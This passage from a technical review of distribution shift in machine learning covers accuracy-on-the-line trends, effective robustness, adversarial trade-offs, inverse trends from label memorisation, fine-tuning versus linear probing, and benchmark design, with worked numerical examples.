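The definition of the label could also cause much of this collapse. The label is the day 7 value minus the day 2 value, so a transcript whose day 2 reading is too high by chance gets a label that is too low. If the readings on the two days have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the label has a correlation of −0.5 with the day 2 reading and +0.5 with the day 7 reading. A model trained on day 2 would then rank the day 7 transcripts in the wrong order even if the cells had not changed. The laboratory methods also differed, with messenger RNA measured in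 the day 2 samples and total RNA in the day 7 sample.

A label that contains the training feature with a minus sign can raise scores on day 2 and lower them on day 7, although Shoeibi and colleagues argue that ordinary leakage would have raised the scores over time instead of lowering them. As a further check, they recomputed the labels so that no transcript in the test contributed to its own label. Scores on the same cell line and day fell sharply, to an R² of 0.051 for ridge regression and 0.081 for the random forest. Between cell lines, both models now had a negative R² (−0.227 and −0.363), and ridge regression's Spearman correlation was −0.205. The apparent transfer between cell lines therefore also depended on how the researchers constructed the label.

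## Image classifiers: when accuracy carries over and when it reverses

Much of the general theory about source and target accuracy comes from research on image classifiers, because images make the question easier to test. Over a decade, researchers have trained many competing models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and hundreds of these models are available to download. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 such models under 213 conditions, whereas TableShift and WhyShift compare about 20 methods each. People have also carefully checked the labels of several shifted image sets, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain a model's loss of accuracy there.

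### A straight line on a probit scale

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy. The table gives the R² of a straight line fitted to these points for some of the shifts they studied. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in a similar way (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
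| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with images from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in a similar way (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in other places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
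| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in other places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The lines are straight on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the z for which Φ(z) equals that accuracy. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches differences near 100%, where a model has little room to improve.

This affects the largest-gap claim. On a line in plain percentages with a slope below 1, the shift gap keeps growing with source accuracy. On a probit scale it can grow and then shrink. Suppose that in a task with two classes, the probit of target accuracy is 0.7 times the probit of source accuracy:

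| Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64.3% | 5.7 |
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 |

The most accurate model has the smallest gap here, and the models rank in the same order on the source and the target.

Changing a model's settings, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it. Logistic regression, nearest-neighbour models and kernel machines (a family that includes support vector machines) lay on the same line as neural networks, so a simple model lost about as much accuracy as a neural network with the same source accuracy. Simple models are usually less accurate than neural networks on the source images, so they are usually less accurate on the target too.

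The evidence on random forests is less clear. Miller and colleagues included them among their models but did not list them among the classical methods that follow the trend. In a simulation, random forests appear in the text among the models on the line, but the caption of the matching plot has random features, which is a different method.

Some shifts produced no clear line. On the breast-cancer slides in Camelyon17, for example, target accuracy still varied widely after each model's results were averaged over ten training runs. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. One possible cause is that images from the same slide resemble one another, so the test set contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

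Pretraining on other data can also change the line. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. The models lost some accuracy on the new photographs, but less than the usual trend predicts. Part of the usual loss therefore seems to come from training on the source, and part from harder target images. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) supports the second explanation, finding that target sets contain more images that models easily confuse with other classes.

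### Why models can fall on one line

To explain the trend, Miller and colleagues used a model with two outcomes, +1 and −1, and d features. In the source, the features of a case with outcome y average μ × y, where μ is a list of d numbers, and each feature has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. In the target, μ becomes αμ + βΔ and the noise becomes γσ. The number α rescales the original signal, Δ is a random direction of length 1, and β is the distance the averages move in that direction. For a linear rule with weights θ,

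probit of source accuracy = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

probit of target accuracy = (α/γ) × probit of source accuracy + (β/γσ) × cos(θ, Δ)

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the shift. With many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the cosine is typically around 1/√d. The researchers' simulation had 100,000 features, which makes it about 0.003. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the last term is no larger than

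(β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

All linear rules then lie close to one line with slope α/γ. This requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the weights.

The two-feature model from the worked example violates that condition because the unstable feature's average is 2 lower in the target, and every rule that is accurate on the source gives that feature a lot of weight. With weights a and b on the stable and unstable features, the last term is −2b / √(a² + b²). From source to target, the probit falls from 2.24 to 0.45 for the best source rule and from 2.12 to 0.71 for equal weights, so the rule with higher source accuracy has lower target accuracy.

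The linear trend can also break down when the pattern of variances and correlations in the feature noise changes. Miller and colleagues found an R² of only 0.44 when they added the same amount of independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images. R² rose to 0.93 when the added noise instead had the same pattern of variances and correlations as the images.

In the Gaussian model, ridge regularisation helps against the first kind of noise. Suppose one feature averages 1 or −1 with a variance of 1, and another averages 0.2 or −0.2 with a variance of 0.01. The second is more informative in the source because it varies so little. In the target, both features gain independent noise with a variance of 1.

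| Rule | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for the source | 98.7% | 59.8% |
| Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 | 86.0% | 76.9% |

The ridge rule is the best possible linear rule for this target. A ridge penalty of λ changes the direction of the weights exactly as if every feature had extra noise of variance λ, so it protects against that shift. This works here because the features stay in their original units. If the analyst rescaled them first, the penalty would correspond to a different pattern of noise. On the source, which has no added noise, the penalty lowers accuracy by 12.7 points.

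### Effective robustness

When models lie on a line, comparing their shift gaps mostly restates their source accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, the target accuracy a model achieves beyond what the trend predicts:

effective robustness = target accuracy − target accuracy predicted from source accuracy

The prediction is fitted to models trained without any robustness method. In the earlier example with a trend of 20 + 0.7 × source accuracy, effective robustness is zero for the two models on the line and −12.5 points for the tree ensemble below it.

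Most of the robustness methods that Taori and colleagues tested gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. Among models with source accuracy above 76%, the best of those trained this way gained 1.1 to 2.1 points on shifts between datasets. More data did not always help, and one network trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below the trend. Robustness to artificial changes such as blur predicted robustness to natural changes weakly at best.

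A change that makes a model less accurate on both the source and the target can still raise its effective robustness. Replacing half the answers of the model above with coin tosses lowers its source accuracy from 99% to 74.5% and its target accuracy from 94.8% to 72.4%. The probit line predicts a target accuracy of 67.8% for a model with 74.5% on the source, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of 4.6 points. Taori and colleagues guard against this with a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in target accuracy that a method causes. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

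Estimating the trend also requires many models. Most of the studies of students, patients and species compare too few to tell a robust model from one that lies above the trend line only because the line is poorly fitted.

### The separate trade-off with adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model fail. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues drew on research into these examples to make a separate argument for a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which a small calculation can illustrate.

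Suppose an outcome and one feature are each +1 or −1, and they match in 90% of cases. A hundred weak features each average 0.3 times the outcome, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A rule that adds up the weak features is 99.9% accurate, because their signals accumulate faster than their noise. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 can reverse all the weak averages, which cuts the rule's accuracy to 0.1%. The strong feature keeps its sign under the same attack, so a rule that uses only that feature stays 90% accurate.

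In reply to this argument, some researchers questioned whether real images force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that the classes in common image datasets lie further apart than an attacker's changes can reach, so a model could in principle be both accurate and robust. They attributed the trade-off seen in practice to the training methods.

An attacker chooses the shift after seeing the model, so the cosine in Miller and colleagues' formula can be close to −1. A natural shift, such as a new hospital or region, does not depend on which model the analyst trained, although it can still affect the features that most models use. Miller and colleagues point out that adversarial accuracy has never followed the line. Ordinary models have almost no adversarial accuracy, while specially trained models with similar source accuracy have some.

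Taori and colleagues tested how much adversarial training helps with natural changes in images. They took neighbouring frames from videos and scored each model on the frame in each group that it handled worst. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness (accuracy beyond what their standard test accuracy predicts) of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. But for one common type of network, adversarial training lowered accuracy on those worst frames by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points. Scoring the worst frame is also more like an attack than an ordinary change of population is. Earlier work found no improvement over ordinary training on new sets of photographs and satellite images. The trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness is therefore poor evidence that a less accurate model will do better at another hospital.

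### Inverse trends and the choice of models

In their large study of image classifiers, Wenzel and colleagues found several patterns but no case where higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that such studies missed these cases because of the models the researchers chose.

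They returned to Camelyon17 with ten copies of a neural network that differed only in their random starting values. They retrained only each network's final layer, a linear classifier, using ten random seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They trained another 24,000 in groups of 24, adding a penalty when members of a group were sensitive to the same features.

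In nearly all of the ten networks, classifiers with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. Ordinary classifiers differed little, but the more varied ones covered a wider range and made the pattern obvious. In some networks, target accuracy first rose with source accuracy and then fell. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trend disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, with similar source accuracies but very different target accuracies.

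They then examined five more datasets and found inverse trends on four. One contains abstracts of scientific papers, which a language model was trained to sort into 172 categories using papers from a different period than the test papers. Another, Waterbirds, contains images of two types of bird against two types of background, and the link between bird and background reverses in the test images.

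The Camelyon17 classifiers are all linear, so the trade-off is between differently trained models of one kind. It shows that the choice of when to stop training can matter, as it did for XGBoost on fluorine compounds, but not that linear models transfer better than flexible ones.

Teney and colleagues object to the common practice of keeping only the models with the highest source accuracy, because it can discard those with the highest target accuracy. But they acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to identify those models without target outcomes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best results of specialised methods on seven image datasets. They also argued that a robustness method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose the final model.

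Teney and colleagues suggest that the trend depends on the size of the shift. Under a mild shift, source and target accuracy rise together. As the shift grows, target accuracy first becomes unpredictable, then falls as source accuracy rises. Under an extreme shift, every model is inaccurate on the target. They call this ordering informal, and it doesn't account for which features change. In the two-feature model, for example, a large change in an unused feature would not lower accuracy. They also note that methods using extra knowledge about the slides exceed both the best source accuracy and the best target accuracy in their experiment, so the trade-off is not a fixed limit for the task.

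### When models memorise wrong labels

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain more specifically how an inverse trend can arise. Their model has a few signal features that separate the two classes perfectly and many nuisance features unrelated to the outcome. The target domain differs only in the nuisance features, so the best rule is the same in both domains.

Their theorem concerns a linear classifier that uses m of the nuisance features. It has three conditions, stated here for cases that the classifier labels positive:

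1. Every nuisance weight that is not zero has a size between τ and M. The classifier is therefore sensitive to each nuisance feature it uses.
2. The shift moves the nuisance features against the classifier. On average, it lowers the score by at least γ for each unit of nuisance weight.
3. The scores are small. None exceeds τγm, the least amount by which the average shift lowers a score.

The theorem also assumes that the nuisance features shift independently, with random variation of scale σ around their average movement. If C is the highest source score, the chance that the shift turns a positive prediction into a negative one is at least 1 − e^−Γ, where

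Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

Suppose that τ and M are both 0.1, γ is 0.5, σ is 1 and C is 2. With 50 nuisance features, the average shift lowers a score by 2.5, only slightly more than the highest score, and the formula guarantees that at least 22% of positive predictions change. With 100 features, the average shift lowers a score by 5, and the guarantee rises to 99%. Many small weights can therefore change nearly all positive predictions when the shift moves every nuisance feature in a harmful direction.

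The third condition is strict because a real classifier usually gives some cases very high scores. A corollary relaxes it by requiring only a share of the cases to have small scores, but the guaranteed number of changed predictions falls as that share shrinks. The corollary also allows a mixture of two shifts that push in opposite directions.

Wrong labels can produce the nuisance weights that the first condition requires. When a training case is mislabeled, its signal features indicate the correct label, so the classifier can reproduce the recorded label only by using other features. A classifier that interpolates, meaning it fits every training label exactly, must do this for every mislabeled case. Sanyal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the noise, the smallest set of weights that interpolates the labels includes at least one large nuisance weight.

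When some training labels are wrong, more data can improve source accuracy while reducing target accuracy. A larger training set helps the classifier learn the signal, but it also contains more errors to memorise. In a simulation with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, Sanyal and colleagues trained lasso logistic regression, a regularised linear model, on data with 20% of the labels wrong. As the training set grew, source accuracy rose and target accuracy fell, whereas both rose when the labels were correct. The lasso penalty, at the strength they used, did not prevent the fall in target accuracy.

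The inverse trend was also strongest when the average shift directly opposed the weights, and it became positive as the two became perpendicular. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' account, in which accuracy under a perpendicular shift rises along a line with accuracy on the training distribution.

Sanyal and colleagues also tested neural networks on two image tasks. In the first, a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5, and the digit's colour was linked to the label. The trend was positive when few training labels were wrong and negative when many were. The second used satellite images in which the type of object was linked to the region. The researchers trained more than 400 networks, with these results:

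| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Trend between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Perfect | Positive |
| Wrong with probability 0.5 | Perfect | Negative |
| Wrong with probability 0.5 | Imperfect | Positive, but weaker |

The imperfect fits came from stopping training early, regularising more strongly or using smaller networks. In these experiments, an unstable feature reversed the trend only when there were also wrong labels and memorisation. In other settings an unstable feature can reverse it alone, as in the two-feature model, which involves neither.

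A fully grown decision tree also memorises its training labels, so tree ensembles might have the same problem. But the theorem covers only linear classifiers, and the label noise in the satellite experiment was extreme.

### A linear classifier on frozen features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found a case where the ranking reverses under shift in favour of a linear model. They started with neural networks that had already learned features from large collections of images. Linear probing freezes those features and trains only a linear classifier on them. Fine-tuning also adjusts the rest of the network. The table gives average accuracies over ten shifts.

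| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83% | 66% | 17 |
| Fine-tuning | 85% | 59% | 26 |

Fine-tuning gained 2 points of accuracy on the source and lost 7 on the target, so the claims about the largest gap and the reversal both hold for these averages. The researchers attribute the loss to feature distortion, which a small example can show.

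Suppose the true outcome is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has produced exactly that feature. In the source data, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing fits a single weight to the feature. The best weight is 1, so the model predicts x₁ + x₂, which is correct everywhere.

Fine-tuning changes the feature and the weight together. If the weight starts at zero and training proceeds in very small steps, the feature becomes 1.27x₁ + x₂ and the weight becomes 0.79, so the model predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂. This is still perfect on the source, but for a target case with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model predicts 0.79 when the true outcome is 1. Because x₂ does not vary in the source data, training never adjusts its coefficient in the feature to match the other changes.

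Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for networks with two linear layers. Stopping fine-tuning early does not solve the problem in their setting, because at no point during fine-tuning does the model do as well on the target as linear probing. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, stopping early kept the model from memorising wrong labels.

The proposed remedy is to train the linear classifier first, then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the example, the weight is already 1 and the source error is already zero when fine-tuning starts, so nothing changes. In real networks, this method changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Averaged over the ten shifts, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point of accuracy on the source and 10 points on the target. It also beat linear probing on both, so the original trade-off was avoidable.

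Fine-tuning can do better than linear probing on the target when the pretrained features are poor, or when the shift is as small as that between CIFAR-10 and a close reproduction of it. A linear probe is also very different from a logistic or ridge regression on tabular data, such as hospital records, because it has a source of stable features that they lack. Its features come from a large neural network whose pretraining may have covered images like those in the target. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that pretraining can leak information about the test data in this way.

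### Whether benchmarks with a positive trend test robustness

Most recently in this dispute, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) questioned the benchmarks themselves. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that a benchmark with a strong positive trend cannot show whether a model relies on unstable features. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals this reliance, and show that the positive trend disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading image benchmarks they audited have the trend.

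Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well at any hospital with similar images, but it will miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. A benchmark must include enough of these patients to expose the error.

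A benchmark can miss such reliance if the shift it tests is too mild. In the two-feature model, equal weights become more accurate than the best source rule only when the unstable feature's signal-to-noise ratio drops below 1.39. Under a milder shift, the best source rule is still more accurate, although it relies on the unstable feature just as much.

The argument supports testing whether a method avoids unstable features on benchmarks where target accuracy does not rise with source accuracy. Those benchmarks would be a poor guide to how often source accuracy misleads in practice, because the selection excludes the cases where it works. Benchmark designers also disagree about what to measure. *NICO++* (2023) treats low concept shift as a merit of an image benchmark.

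A trend that is positive over a whole dataset can also reverse on some groups of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models on each dataset and searched the target examples for such groups. Their method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to make the correlation between source and target accuracy as negative as possible for a group of a given size. The table gives the largest group with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

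| Dataset | Models | Target examples | Largest group with an inverse trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects from different photo collections | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
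| Photographs and artworks, tested on sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the target images and −0.60 within the selected group. The group contained more patients with certain conditions of the lung lining, so the model that scores best overall could be a worse choice for a hospital with many such patients.

Large groups like these are easier to find than it may seem. Suppose model A is right on 900 of 1,000 images, model B on 800, and both on 750. A alone is then right on 150 images. If 101 of those are removed, A is right on 799 of the remaining 899 images and B on 800. Removing about a tenth of the images reverses the ranking, even though the remaining images need not have anything in common.

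The stronger evidence is that the inverse trend also held for other models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. The trend weakened but persisted when the two sets had different architectures. Random groups of images kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. These checks used new models but not new images, and an analyst would still need a way to recognise in advance the cases where the trend reverses. The researchers tried to describe the groups automatically but did not get consistent results.

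They also tested vision-language models that had not been trained specifically on the source data. On the selected groups, these models' source and target accuracies were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.62 to 1.00. This would make sense if the inverse trend comes from features that models learn from a particular source, although some of these models may have seen the public datasets during pretraining. The preprint states that the overall positive trend "is often" an artefact of combining different examples, while the published abstract says only that it "can be".

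Newer benchmarks include the reversal by design. *SpurAudio* (2026), an audio benchmark, pairs test recordings of one class with backgrounds that accompanied other classes in the training examples. Accuracy fell further as these misleading pairings became more common. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports a gain of 38.9 points over ordinary training on Waterbirds, using a small number of unlabelled target images. The background in Waterbirds is known to mislead, and the result does not show how often natural shifts reverse a feature so completely.
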